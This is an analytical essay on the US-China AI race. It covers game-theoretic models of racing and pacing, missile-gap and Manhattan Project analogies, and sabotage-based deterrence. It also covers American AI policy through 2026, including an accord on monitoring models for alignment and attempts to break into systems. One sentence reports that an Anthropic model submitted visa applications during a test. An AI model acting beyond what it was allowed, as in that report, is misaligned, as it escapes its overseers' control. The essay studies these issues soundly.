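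In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. When the best AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. Instead of racing, the firms can pace, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

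A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. That is worth (1 − g)α to a firm if its rival's speed stays the same, but only (1 − g)(α − β) if the rival speeds up too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that only racing is stable if the rate of disasters is below the smaller amount, both racing and pacing are stable if it is between the two, and only pacing is stable if it is above the larger.

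With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the dividing lines are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If g, the rate at which safety advances, is 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the pace of safety gives up less growth. But if AI is already too far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

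Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. When safety advances at half of full speed (g = 1/2), a year of hidden work gives the firm a lead worth six months of racing. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten L by tracking companies' internal models. They model firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

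This result differs from the finding that information makes a race more dangerous because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so they can also use information to check whether the other is keeping its pace down. Revealing that two countries are nearly level could therefore be harmful if they have no agreement and no means of responding, but countries trying to hold each other to a slower pace need to see each other's progress.

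Fudenberg and Koh describe two other models of parts of this problem. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examine how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects what each competitor invests in safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race to use a risky technology in which a country that waits can learn more about it, so waiting has a benefit of its own even though it is also a concession to the rival. Abraham and colleagues cite a third model, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), on whether changing the cost of compute can promote cooperation.

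### Whether a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead gives a country room to be careful. In its model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity, so a larger lead means a smaller chance of disaster.

But that model assigns capabilities to the teams, which do not have to compete for them. A country that wants a larger lead has to speed up, and its rival may do the same. If both raise their capability by 0.3, the lead does not change and the leader is no safer. Speeding up can also increase enmity, which lowers the leader's safety even if its lead stays the same.

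A leader must also be willing to give up some of its lead to take precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always is, because it gains nothing by winning more easily. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader earns more with every advance, and it never slows down if the rate of disasters is low. The United States might resemble the second leader, since Aschenbrenner wants a lead in superintelligence to bring military dominance as well as safety, and the months it uses to develop weapons cannot also be used for precautions.

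Katzke and Futerman object that a large lead would itself be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival might attack American data centres before the United States gained a decisive advantage. They think the rival would hold back in only three cases. It might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. It might not know about American progress, but they think such secrecy is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres. Or it might think it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

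This objection is strongest against people who expect total dominance. Expecting a smaller advantage weakens both the objection and the case for racing, as in the dilemma that Lawfare describes.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, which the United States would consider as bad as losing control. It would therefore build the system, because 10% is the lower risk. Aschenbrenner would argue that a longer lead could reduce the 10%. His critics would reply that an agreement could reduce the 20%, perhaps to less than the risk of going ahead. Game theory cannot determine which risk is easier to reduce, because that is a practical question.

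#### How much time safety research gets

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and that of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

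With these numbers, however, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival is careful, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Caution would be the better response to a careful rival only if racing alone were worth less than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can reply that only the order of the numbers matters, and that cooperation brings other benefits, such as joint safety research, that would break the tie. They do not take a position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race.

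Their argument about time is more persuasive. Advocates of racing say that faster AI development helps safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and can use them as assistants. Safety research may well need advanced models, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it, and so know less about safety when they reach each new level of capability.

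Better AI assistants could make up for some of the lost time, but a company in a race has a reason to use them to improve its next model instead. Some safety measures, such as passing laws and negotiating agreements, also depend on people, and AI cannot speed them up very much.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that much safety research consists of tests for whether a model is dangerous. They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI's capabilities stay within the range the developer can handle. A test can show that the next model would go beyond that range, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A developer with a lead can stop for a while without being overtaken, but one committed to staying ahead cannot stop, however good its tests are.

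### The assumption that safety costs speed

These models mostly assume that a competitor must give up speed to gain safety. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, calculate a team's score by subtracting its safety from its capability. If a precaution did not slow a team down, dropping it would not raise the team's score, so even bitter rivals would keep it.

The assumption that safety makes a company less competitive is wrong for some precautions. A model that misunderstands its instructions is less safe and less useful, so fixing it helps a company compete. Better security slows researchers down, but it also stops rivals from catching up by stealing their work. Rushing can also cause delays, as it has at OpenAI. Abraham and colleagues recognise that accidents caused by rushing could turn the public against AI and stall a country's progress.

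The assumption is more realistic for the precautions most relevant to loss of control. Testing a model for months before using it, or abandoning a training run after a worrying result, takes time that a rival can use. Competition should therefore reduce these precautions first, while companies continue to invest in the kinds of safety that customers pay for. A company could then spend more on safety every year and still neglect the most serious risks.

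Several other simplifications affect what the models can show about the United States and China.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that full precautions remove all danger, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a very long lead may not be enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed, so their model cannot test the claim that safety research progresses faster when AI does.

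The two-country models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although companies set much of the pace. An American lab may be eight months ahead of its Chinese competitors but only weeks ahead of another American lab. In that case, the shorter lead limits how cautious it can be without falling behind, and a larger lead over China would not help. Setting the same safety requirements for every American company would help, because the most capable one would still win and none could overtake it by skipping precautions.

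Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on the dangers and rewards. Real governments may disagree, and either may misjudge the other. In the first payoff table, a country that races alone gains 1. If Beijing thought the expected loss from racing was only 0.5, it would race whatever Washington did. Washington might put the loss at 1.5 and much prefer that both countries take care, but once Beijing raced, Washington would do better to race too, unless a second racer added more than 1 to the expected loss.

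## How belief in a race can start one

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, and those steps alarm another state, which responds with similar ones. The first state then treats the response as proof that it was right to worry.

With AI, the loop would start when American officials point to Chinese progress. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" turning AI into a weapon. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* shows that major AI companies made similar arguments in their advice on the White House's action plan. Washington then removes rules to speed up American companies and keeps advanced chips from Chinese ones. Beijing sees that its rival says it intends to win and is withholding equipment China needs to compete. Because it cannot be sure whether Washington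 wants safety or dominance, it prepares for the worst by building its own chip industry and guarding its researchers. American officials can then cite these preparations as evidence that China is racing.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack and defence look alike. Defensive and offensive AI are very hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can be used to run a chatbot, look for holes in a country's own software or plan an attack. It is less clear whether AI makes attacking easier. In Perry World House's collection, James Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to better sensors and weapons.

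The loop also requires both states to act mainly out of fear. If one intends to expand regardless of what the other does, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s, the other's restraint only helps it. Some people who favour racing see China this way. One test is whether China's behaviour changes when America's does.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first two satellites. A CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to the estimate that American analysts drafted in response. They judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort.

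| Source of the figure | When | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force forecast | Late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
| CIA forecast | Early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960, 100 by mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies | Around the start of 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | | 2 at the end of 1960, and 4 at the height of the controversy |

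The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives the forecasts for 1960 and the count of two, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the count of four. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, so the American error came partly from assumptions about what a determined Soviet Union would do. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which would operate the new American missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the error by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages.

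John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and became president in January 1961. Within weeks his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap. The administration still sped up its missile programmes, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range ones. Around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in ICBMs, with a larger force than Americans had feared about a decade earlier.

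The mistaken belief was only one cause of this. The Soviet Union would have wanted many ICBMs anyway, since it had few other ways to strike the United States. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), an internal talking paper, also argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The case is good evidence that a false belief can speed up an arms race, and that correcting the belief may not slow the race down.

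### The atomic bomb

American work on the atomic bomb began with a fear of Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The Manhattan Project started in 1942. That same year the German army decided a bomb would come too late for the war and stopped giving the work priority, but the Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

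The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb on 16 July. By then they had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, the roughly $2 billion already spent and the hope of influencing the Soviet Union. AI programmes that began from fear of a rival might also acquire new purposes and continue after the fear had gone.

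The Manhattan Project also offers a more encouraging example. Some of its scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. The paper places this after Germany's defeat, but Robert Oppenheimer first took the worry to Compton in the summer of 1942, when both still feared a German bomb. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Fear of a rival therefore did not stop these scientists from taking the danger seriously. However, they could use physics to calculate their risk, and nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

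### Where the comparisons fail

ICBMs and atomic bombs had no commercial customers, and governments would not have paid for them without enemies. AI companies would build data centres even if the United States and China were allies. A new Chinese data centre is therefore much weaker evidence of hostile intent than a new missile base. Competition for customers could also keep AI development fast even if the two governments stopped fearing each other.

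AI is also harder to measure than missiles were. Belief in the missile gap ended once satellite photographs and other intelligence showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Satellites can help count AI chips, but even for Huawei's Horinger site the highest plausible estimate was almost four times the lowest, and photographs can't show what a model can do. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and that each might enter a war expecting to win. However, anyone can test an American or Chinese model on the day of its release, which is far more access than the CIA had to Soviet missiles. The uncertainty is greatest for models that companies have not released.

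Governments may race for prestige as well as out of fear. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Barnhart's work on the role of prestige in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government competing for prestige might not slow down if its rival became less threatening.

### Signs of the loop in AI

China's reactions to American policy are easiest to see in chips and the materials for making them.

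| American step | What China did next | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, from August 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands had also restricted chipmaking equipment |
| The same controls | Set up a third state chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024 | The first such fund dates from 2014 |
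| Tighter controls, 2 December 2024 | Banned exports of both metals to the United States the next day | None obvious |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Proposed a world AI cooperation organisation three days later | China's annual AI conference was already due that week |
| The same plan | Issued the AI Plus policy in August 2025 | The premier had announced AI Plus in March 2024 |
| Permission to sell H200 chips, December 2025 | Limited imports of the H200 | Protecting Chinese chipmakers |

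The bans on metals were retaliation. The chip fund continued a policy that was eight years old when the controls began, so the controls probably made China's drive for its own chips more urgent but did not start it. The H200 decision suggests that the loop is hard to reverse, since Beijing did not go back to relying on American chips when Washington loosened its controls.

America's chip controls may have spurred Chinese progress that in turn influenced American policy. The controls left Chinese labs short of chips, which Kyle Chan thinks is one reason the labs became so good at using them efficiently. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an inexpensive model that rivalled leading American ones, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Trump had ordered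 a plan for winning the race four days before that remark, and the White House published it six months later, so alarm about DeepSeek may have shaped the plan but is unlikely to have caused it.

China responded to the plan by proposing an international organisation and telling its industries to use more AI, which did not look like a sprint to AGI. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of defeat. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may still feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. For now, the evidence that belief in a race is feeding one is good for chips but weak for AGI.

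### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A state that fears falling behind could try to stop its rival instead of catching up. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller examines preventive attacks, which a state makes to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power stations, AI models or researchers, with methods ranging from hacking to assassination and missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues recall two preventive attacks that were considered but never carried out. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

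In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that war over AGI is unlikely. According to the newsletter Import AI, the risk in their framework depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state going to war to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast.

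The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring sudden, decisive and lasting power. That belief is also the main argument for racing. An American official who persuades Beijing that the winner will rule the world gives it a reason to attack American data centres. Mueller argues that such beliefs matter more than what AGI can really do, and advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. But Mueller notes that companies, which gain from big claims, influence these beliefs more than the American government does.

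There are good reasons to expect restraint. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Mueller adds that if China plans to follow rather than lead, it would prefer spying on American labs to bombing them. The risk of an attack would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, or if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

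### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Their argument starts from the claim that a state racing to superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it. They also have the means, since frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this should expect rivals to disable its project, so it has little reason to start. *AI Governance to Avoid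 Extinction* (2025) also describes mutual sabotage as a possible default, and suggests the threat of sabotage alone could make countries police themselves.

A state would first spy on a rival's developers, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly hack its data centres or power stations, and bomb them only if hacking failed. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make this order of escalation clear, put data centres far from cities, allow inspections and leave data centres unfortified. They compare this last step to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

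#### When to attack

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that governments would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic while people still direct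 the work. If they withdraw gradually, a rival may not be able to tell when a recursion has begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it is only partly convincing. A developer may well give up if its training runs keep failing. But they also want early attacks to serve as warnings, and an attack can't do that if it looks like an ordinary software fault.

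#### Whether the threat is believable

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Smaller attacks are more feasible but could still escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer risking American dominance to launching such an attack. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its smaller AI programme to destroy its rival's larger one, so threatening to retaliate against China's data centres might not protect American ones.

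Mazarr also thinks the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither had to attack early. Under MAIM, each side has to attack before the other succeeds, and Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme depends on striking first, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

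They are more convincing when they say that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their proposal. States would be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and agreed limits might make that less dangerous. But a policy that treats sabotage as legitimate could make it more common.

Oscar Delaney later estimated, in an essay for IAPS, a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage works as its supporters expect. The same guesses also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious attacks and the United States does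 not back down.

#### Making attacks less useful

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, monitor each other's progress closely, and spread out and protect their own data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

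This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Protection mostly adds little power to attack, so it should alarm a rival less than new weapons would. But it takes time and money that companies may resist spending. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that a rival could see fortified data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. The defences would also make it harder for other countries to stop a project whose developers were losing control of their AI.

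## What the race framing has done to government rules

American officials have cited the race with China as a reason both to remove rules on AI developers and to impose export controls on chips, which are among the strictest AI rules the United States has. The Biden and Trump administrations both said they wanted to beat China, but they made nearly opposite choices about safety testing and chip sales. It is therefore hard to tell whether the race caused a given decision or only made it easier to defend.

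### Repealing the Biden order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which made sharing the results voluntary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and said they threatened American technological leadership. On 23 January Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

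The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, in a passage that complained that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas but did not mention China. That promise came before DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the revocation, so R1 cannot have been the reason for the repeal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

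The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on the race much more openly. Its first line says that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its recommendations included buying more AI for the government, especially for the Department of Defense, and discouraging states from regulating AI.

AI companies had asked for much of this a few months earlier. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the plan and used competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, saying this would help protect national security. Anthropic asked the government to remove obstacles to using AI, but also to build up its own ability to test powerful models. The overlap between these requests and the plan is only weak evidence that the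 companies influenced it, because the administration already wanted fewer rules.

The plan's wording may have done some harm in China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said its opening line made things very hard for people who were arguing for safety guardrails in China.

### State laws

The race argument has been less successful against state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of how people used them. A year later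 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, although Republicans controlled both chambers. Many Republican governors and senators wanted to keep their states' power to protect children and consumers. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later drafted a framework for legislation that would override those laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still listed it as a proposal in July 2026.

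Companies have spent heavily on this fight. A political fund called Leading the Future, started by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who favour AI and opposes policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta set up two more political funds and paid for an advocacy group that ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. This spending shows how much the companies think state rules could cost them, but not whether voters or legislators believe the argument about China.

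### Selling chips to the rival

The chip controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of belief in a race leading to a rule. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials and researchers who in 2021 worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China reaching AGI first. Also in 2021, a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people who had worked on these questions at think tanks then joined the White House and helped write the policy. Officials cited the race in private as well as in public, so it was probably a real motive.

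Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue, is the hardest to reconcile with that explanation. A country that expects the first AGI to decide the contest would not sell its rival the chips to build one. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks said it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

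Phenomenal World (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that American technology companies had earned about as much as they could under the controls and wanted foreign buyers. The sums involved fit this explanation, but Sacks may still have been sincere, since dependence on American chips would give Washington some power over Chinese companies. Beijing evidently saw that danger too when it limited imports of the H200.

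Critics of the sales also appeal to the race. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, calls compute China's main chokepoint and argues that the American advantage will last only if government policy preserves it. In April 2026 a House committee advanced several bills to tighten export controls, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in permitted locations. Chatham House expects controls alone to do little to slow China, partly because smugglers get around them.

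Members of Congress and the White House both want to win the race, but they disagree about whether selling chips helps. Appealing to "the race" therefore doesn't settle which chip policy to choose.

### Reviews, a ban and an accord

During 2026 the administration began to do some of what it had rejected in 2025, mostly because it was worried about hacking.

On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let national security agencies examine their most capable models for cyberattack risks before release. Companies can decline, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government kept the details of the reviews confidential. In September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish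 them.

That same month, June, the government did block two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. As Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), officials had to use export control law because the United States has no AI-specific safety law. The ban counts against the view that the race always favours speed, because Washington held back a leading American company's best products. It also shows how a government can regulate without admitting it. Export law exists to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but officials used it to deal with a fault in an American product.

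In September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a joint slowdown, Trump refused and said: "Whoever wins AI, wins." But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

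1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt by the model to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

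Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took the message to be that the companies should press ahead. The Accord leaves open the possibility of making its terms law later.

The administration soon went a little further. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. A new task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told AI companies to report such behaviour and correct it at once. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. According to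 Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it commissioned a report on cyber, biological and control risks and did not discuss new laws or rules.

In December the six companies agreed that by 31 December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting by then on whether it is complying. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

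The Accord goes further in one respect than the Biden order that Trump revoked, which required companies to report their tests but not to hire auditors. However, Biden's order was legally binding, whereas a company that ignores the Accord risks only the president's displeasure. That could still hurt the company, since the government showed in June that it can keep a model off the market.

### Cause or justification

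On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman called the race "a rationalization of policy" in the United States, a justification officials add after choosing a policy. One way to test this is to work out what a government would do under each possible motive.

| Decision | A government racing to AGI | A government doing what US companies want | A government that dislikes regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
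| Revoke Biden's order | Would do it | Would do it | Would do it |
| Override state AI laws | Would do it | Would do it | Would do it |
| Restrict chip exports, 2022 | Would do it | Would not, if it listened to chipmakers | Would not |
| Sell H200 chips to China | Would not | Would, if it listened to chipmakers | Would do it |
| Block two Anthropic models | Would not | Would not | Would not |
| Sign a voluntary safety accord | Might, if it cost little time | Might, to avoid a law | Might, to avoid a law |

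The deregulation that people most often blame on the race is poor evidence of the race's influence, because every motive in the table would lead to it. The chip controls are evidence that the race shaped policy under Biden, but the H200 sales are evidence against this under Trump. None of the three motives explains the June ban. Officials seem to have feared a specific danger enough to act against their usual preferences.

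Comparing the two administrations also casts doubt on the idea that the race caused deregulation. Some of Biden's senior officials believed that AGI might come soon and bring lasting dominance, yet Biden required companies to report their safety tests. In a farewell address, he said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and also asked for safeguards. Trump's advisers were more doubtful about AGI and removed the requirement. Two administrations are a very small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Still, a long-standing dislike of regulation predicts the difference between them better than belief in a race to AGI does.

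The hope of economic growth could explain much of Trump's support for few rules and large chip sales. Garekar reports that he sees AI as supercharging the American economy, and a president who thought so would want both policies even without a rivalry with China.

#### Lobbying

Technology companies have often cited competition with China to argue for policies unrelated to AGI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He also told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger military AI budget to counter China, and the Pentagon's request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how the same argument came to be used for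 subsidies and export controls as well as deregulation, to the benefit of the largest AI companies.

People who use an argument to support whatever they already want probably have other reasons for wanting it, but the argument can still persuade others. Samm Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's 99–1 vote is a strong counterexample.

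Lobbying explains less about Trump's decisions than critics of the industry suggest, partly because the companies disagree. Anthropic wants tight chip controls, while Nvidia wants to sell its chips. In September 2026 Trump rejected a request that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sided with Trump, so the president may have been listening to Nvidia instead. Transformer also points to officials who used to work for technology investors, and to gifts of $1 million each from several companies and executives to Trump's inauguration fund. Each gift was less than half a per cent of the $239 million raised. The gifts are better evidence that the donors wanted access than that they bought a particular decision.

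#### Two studies of the framing

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether giving up regulation would improve it. Abiri calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if faster development brings a lasting lead, rules slow innovation a great deal, and the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safety lost. Abiri tests these three assumptions against official statements, company submissions and earlier research, and rejects them all.

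Abiri's best evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is fair evidence about models, but it leaves out the much larger gap in chips. The evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental rules. One review that Abiri cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which supports the claim that regulation need not be costly, but not Abiri's stronger claim that it often helps. On security, Abiri argues that deregulation would first expose the country to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, then make biological weapons easier to build, and finally leave people unable to control AGI. Abiri gives reasons for these predictions but does not measure how much any rule would reduce the danger.

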